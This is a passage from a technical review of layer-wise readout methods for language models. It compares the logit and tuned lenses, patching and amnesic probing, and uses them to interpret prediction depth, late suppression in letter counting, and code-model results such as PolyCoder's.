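The logit lens can also miss a prediction that is present in another form. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B on an English passage, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often gave the input token as the top prediction in more than half of the layers.

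In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter models differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens greatly reduced this bias and gave lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested.

Agreement can fall when the format of the residual stream changes, even if no information disappears. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates of the residual stream become extremely large around layer 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that token A has a score of 3 and token C a score of 0. One coordinate then jumps from 0 to 50. C's unembedding column has 0.1 at that coordinate and A's has 0, so C's score rises to 5 and C becomes the top prediction. If a later layer removes the large value, A becomes the top prediction again,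 because the information that favoured it was still there.

Agreement starts to climb around layer 20 in both GPT-Neo-2.7B and the two larger code models. All three have the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters. The similarity in where the climb starts may be a coincidence, especially since the code models' curves probably come from single feed-forward updates.

Another kind of readout gives further evidence of mismatch. In *SimLens*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) keep only the vectors of the prompt's first and last tokens at a middle layer and run them through the model's remaining layers. They tested this on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, using lightly fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC, a set of science questions, the method reached the full model's accuracy by layer 18, while the logit lens only began to improve at layer 21.

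On yes/no questions at layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, the method was right 84.9% of the time, while decoding that layer directly was right 0.0% of the time. Random guessing between yes and no would be right about half the time, so direct decoding must have produced other tokens, which suggests a format problem. The method's accuracy also suggests that the last position had already collected most of the information it needed from the question. But it doesn't prove that layer 16 already contained the answer, because the model's upper layers still processed the vectors.

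### Causal tests of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affect the lens's output. They then erased each direction by replacing the stream's component along that direction with its average value, and measured how much the model's own output changed.

At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, each direction's effect on the lens closely tracked its effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and even the directions with the least effect on the lens had some effect on the model's output.

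In a further test, the researchers replaced the values along the ten most important directions with those from another text, then compared how the lens's distribution and the model's changed. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the changes were more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. They were least similar in the early layers, so the lens is least reliable where PolyCoder's agreement peaks.

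These tests support the tuned lens as a measure of information that affects the output, but they don't establish that the top token at layer 7 is a step in the computation. Erasing a direction can change the output through later attention and feed-forward sublayers, even if the model never uses that direction to rank tokens at layer 7. The tested models were also small and trained mostly on English.

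Prediction depth under the tuned lens tracks a separate sign of difficulty, which is how late in training the model learns an answer. For Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which each answer settled with the training step after which it stopped changing. Answers learned later also tended to settle at later layers in all 11 tasks they list. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens in eight of them. On one task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

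### What a trained readout can add

A trained readout can predict a token from a layer's vector even if the model doesn't make that prediction at that layer. After layer 1, the residual stream at the token `self` still contains much of that token's embedding. A readout trained on code can learn to map this embedding to a dot, because a dot usually follows `self`. The model might produce the dot through a different computation at layer 9. The readout would then agree with the final output at layer 1 even if no part of the model had started to raise the dot's score.

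This can happen even with the tuned lens, which learns only from the model's output. If the model always predicts a dot after `self`, the lens's translator can learn that rule too.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the tuned lens's training may hide intermediate steps, so this lens can underestimate real dips, while the logit lens can create false ones.

### Later layers that lower the right answer

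Suppression occurs when an answer is already present in the model and a later component lowers its score. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that this happens when language models count letters. They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The correct answers to the 10,000 test prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers fairly evenly.

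The count was still easy to find inside the models. The researchers trained linear classifiers for each letter on the residual stream and tested them on unseen words. At the word's last token, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate in most layers, even when the model answered incorrectly. At the prompt's last token, where the model has to answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems to get lost between the two positions.

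Datta and colleagues looked for suppression by using the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one. Over about 100 wrong answers per model, this gap grew mostly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention sublayer added about 9 percentage points to the gap and its feed-forward sublayer added about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late change, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward sublayer. The larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

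The growing gap between the wrong and correct answers does not by itself show that later layers suppress the correct one. Every prompt in this sample ends in a wrong answer, so the gap has to be positive at the last layer. The gap can also grow while the correct answer becomes more probable. Suppose "1" rises from 5% to 60% in the last layers, and the correct answer, "2", rises from 5% to 30%. The gap grows from 0 to 30 points, although the correct answer becomes six times as probable. Plotting the correct token's own score would help distinguish suppression from a wrong answer that rises faster.

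The researchers also used activation patching: they changed the word, the letter or both in a prompt, then restored one component's original output at a time. Restoring one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of about 10–15%, moving the model further from the correct answer. This suggests that the head interferes with the correct count.

Most other heads had small, scattered effects. Datta and colleagues say patching isolates suppression less precisely than their logit lens analysis does. A more direct test would be to replace the late feed-forward updates with their average values and check whether the model then counts correctly.

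Even if the interpretation is right, late suppression of this kind explains a fall in correctness, not a temporary dip in agreement, because the suppressed count is never the final prediction. Such suppression could account for tokens that are right at a middle layer and wrong at the end, such as the 8% of tokens in *Darkness Visible*. For agreement to dip temporarily, the final token must lose first place and then regain it. The opposed sublayers in CodeLlama show how one update can reduce a token's lead and another restore it, although `))` usually kept first place there.

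### Middle layers that use another language

A middle layer might also represent the right concept with a different word. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* studies this in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both with 32 layers. The researchers gave the models four short examples of translation between two programming languages, followed by a new snippet to translate. They used 581 snippets, each written in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python, and tested all 42 translation directions. After each prediction, they added the expected token to the text so that a wrong prediction would not affect later ones.

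The expected tokens and every language's keywords had little probability in the first half of the layers. Both began to rise sharply around layer 15, with keywords and English words ahead at first. The expected tokens overtook them in later layers. This happened gradually in CodeLlama, while in Llama 3.1 most of the expected token's rise came in the top three layers.

Their example of a Java loop translated into Rust shows the detour more clearly. Rust writes a range of numbers with two dots, but CodeLlama's middle layers gave tokens such as `range`, `until` and `interval`. A comparison with the final output would count these as disagreement, although they mean nearly the same thing as the dots. Agreement would come late because the last step is to choose the notation.

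The counts probably overstate how much of this is translation. Many programming keywords are English words, and C++ and C#, the programming languages that contributed most, have some of the longest keyword lists. English words already appeared among the top ten tokens in CodeLlama's early layers, where their probability was negligible. The vocabulary contains so many English words that ten arbitrary tokens would often include one. Comparing the results with randomly drawn tokens would show how much of the English exceeds chance.

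Other results in the study don't depend on turning vectors into tokens. The researchers compared the models' vectors for equivalent snippets in different languages. The match improved with depth in most layers, and the average score just before the final layer was about 0.9 out of 1. They also removed neurons that seemed specific to one language. For C#, they struggled to find neurons whose removal didn't also harm performance in other languages. Yin et al. likewise found both language-specific neurons and neurons that matter for code generation in general.

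The models therefore seem to share a good deal between languages, but this doesn't establish that they also pass through words from other languages during ordinary completion. A translation prompt contains two programming languages, which could bring up words from several more. Testing this explanation for `range` in the Llama example would require checking which tokens displaced it at layers 22 to 26. Words like `until` or `interval` would support the explanation, but a newline or an unrelated fragment would not.

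### Why the two PolyCoder results differ

Agreement in the 2.7-billion-parameter PolyCoder rises steeply only after layer 25 of 32, while correct predictions in the 400-million-parameter version settle around layers 6 to 8 of 24. But the two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| | PolyCoder 2.7B | PolyCoder 400M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 32 | 24 |
| Vector | Probably one feed-forward update | Residual stream |
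| Readout | Unembedding, with no trained map | Tuned lens |
| Target | The model's final token | The real next token, where the final prediction is right |
| Result reported | Agreement at each layer | Average layer at which the token settles |
| Context | A prefix of one line, up to 188 tokens | At least 1,024 tokens |

Comparing an average with a curve can exaggerate the gap between the two models, but it can't explain all of it. If the small model's correct predictions settle at layer 8 on average and none settle before layer 1, at most 44% can settle after layer 16. More than half are therefore settled by two-thirds of the model's depth. At the same relative depth, the large model's agreement has only begun to rise slowly.

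The results probably differ mainly because of which vector is decoded, since the top token decoded from a layer's update is a poor guide to the top token decoded from the residual stream. The choice of readout would widen the gap, because the tuned lens corrects for differences in how layers represent information.

The choice of target probably also makes the small model look earlier, because its average leaves out the predictions that the model gets wrong.

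The effect of context is harder to predict. Lines in Haider and colleagues' files average 13 to 16 tokens, so many of their prefixes must be very short. They found that agreement came later with longer prefixes, which would make the small model's early agreement more surprising, since it had far more context. But a thousand tokens of a real file contain variable names and repeated patterns that can make the next token easier to predict.

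To separate these causes, an experimenter could start with the 2.7-billion-parameter model and the original files and change one thing at a time:

1. Read the residual stream instead of the feed-forward update.
2. Add the final normalisation, and then a tuned lens trained on code.
3. Count only the positions where the final token matches the file.
4. Supply at least 1,024 tokens of the preceding file.
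5. Repeat every measurement on the 400-million-parameter model.

If the first change moves most of the agreement to the early layers, the difference between the results comes mainly from which vector each experiment read. If the large model still matches its final prediction only in late layers after the fourth change, its size or training becomes the more likely cause. The effects may depend on each other, so testing every combination of vector, readout and context would be safer. For example, a tuned lens could greatly improve the reading of the residual stream but do little for single updates.

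### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect readout would show only what information a layer contains. The stream also carries information left over from earlier steps, which later layers may ignore. The letter-counting models are an extreme case, because a classifier could often find the correct count in models that answered near chance.

One way to test for use is to remove the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method called amnesic probing, which finds the direction $w$ that a linear classifier uses and removes the stream's component along it:

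$$\tilde x=x-\frac{x\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The model then continues from $\tilde x$. If its performance gets much worse, the removed information probably mattered. If nothing changes, the model may still have used it, because another component can supply the same information. The erasure can also leave part of the information behind or damage something else, so the experimenter should compare the result with that of removing random directions.

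Patching tests whether the information is enough to change the output. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes a patching experiment that doesn't rely on the tuned lens. The researchers ran a model on a question with the options A to D and replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they replaced the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in later layers.

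The early vector at that position therefore didn't determine what kind of answer the model would give, regardless of which token a lens decoded from it. Later layers could still collect the options from the rest of the prompt. The depth of the change matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models. It didn't match in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral" ranked near the top in the middle layers even though it wasn't one of the options.

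The same approach could settle whether Llama 1 7B already encodes `range` at layer 10. An experimenter could take the layer 10 vector from the end of `for i in` and put it into a prompt that normally leads to `enumerate`. If the model then wrote `range`, the vector would contain enough information to change the answer. Erasing that information in the original prompt would test whether the prediction depends on it. To explain the later dip, the experimenter would replace the updates at layers 20 to 26 with their averages, one at a time, and see which replacements kept `range` in first place.
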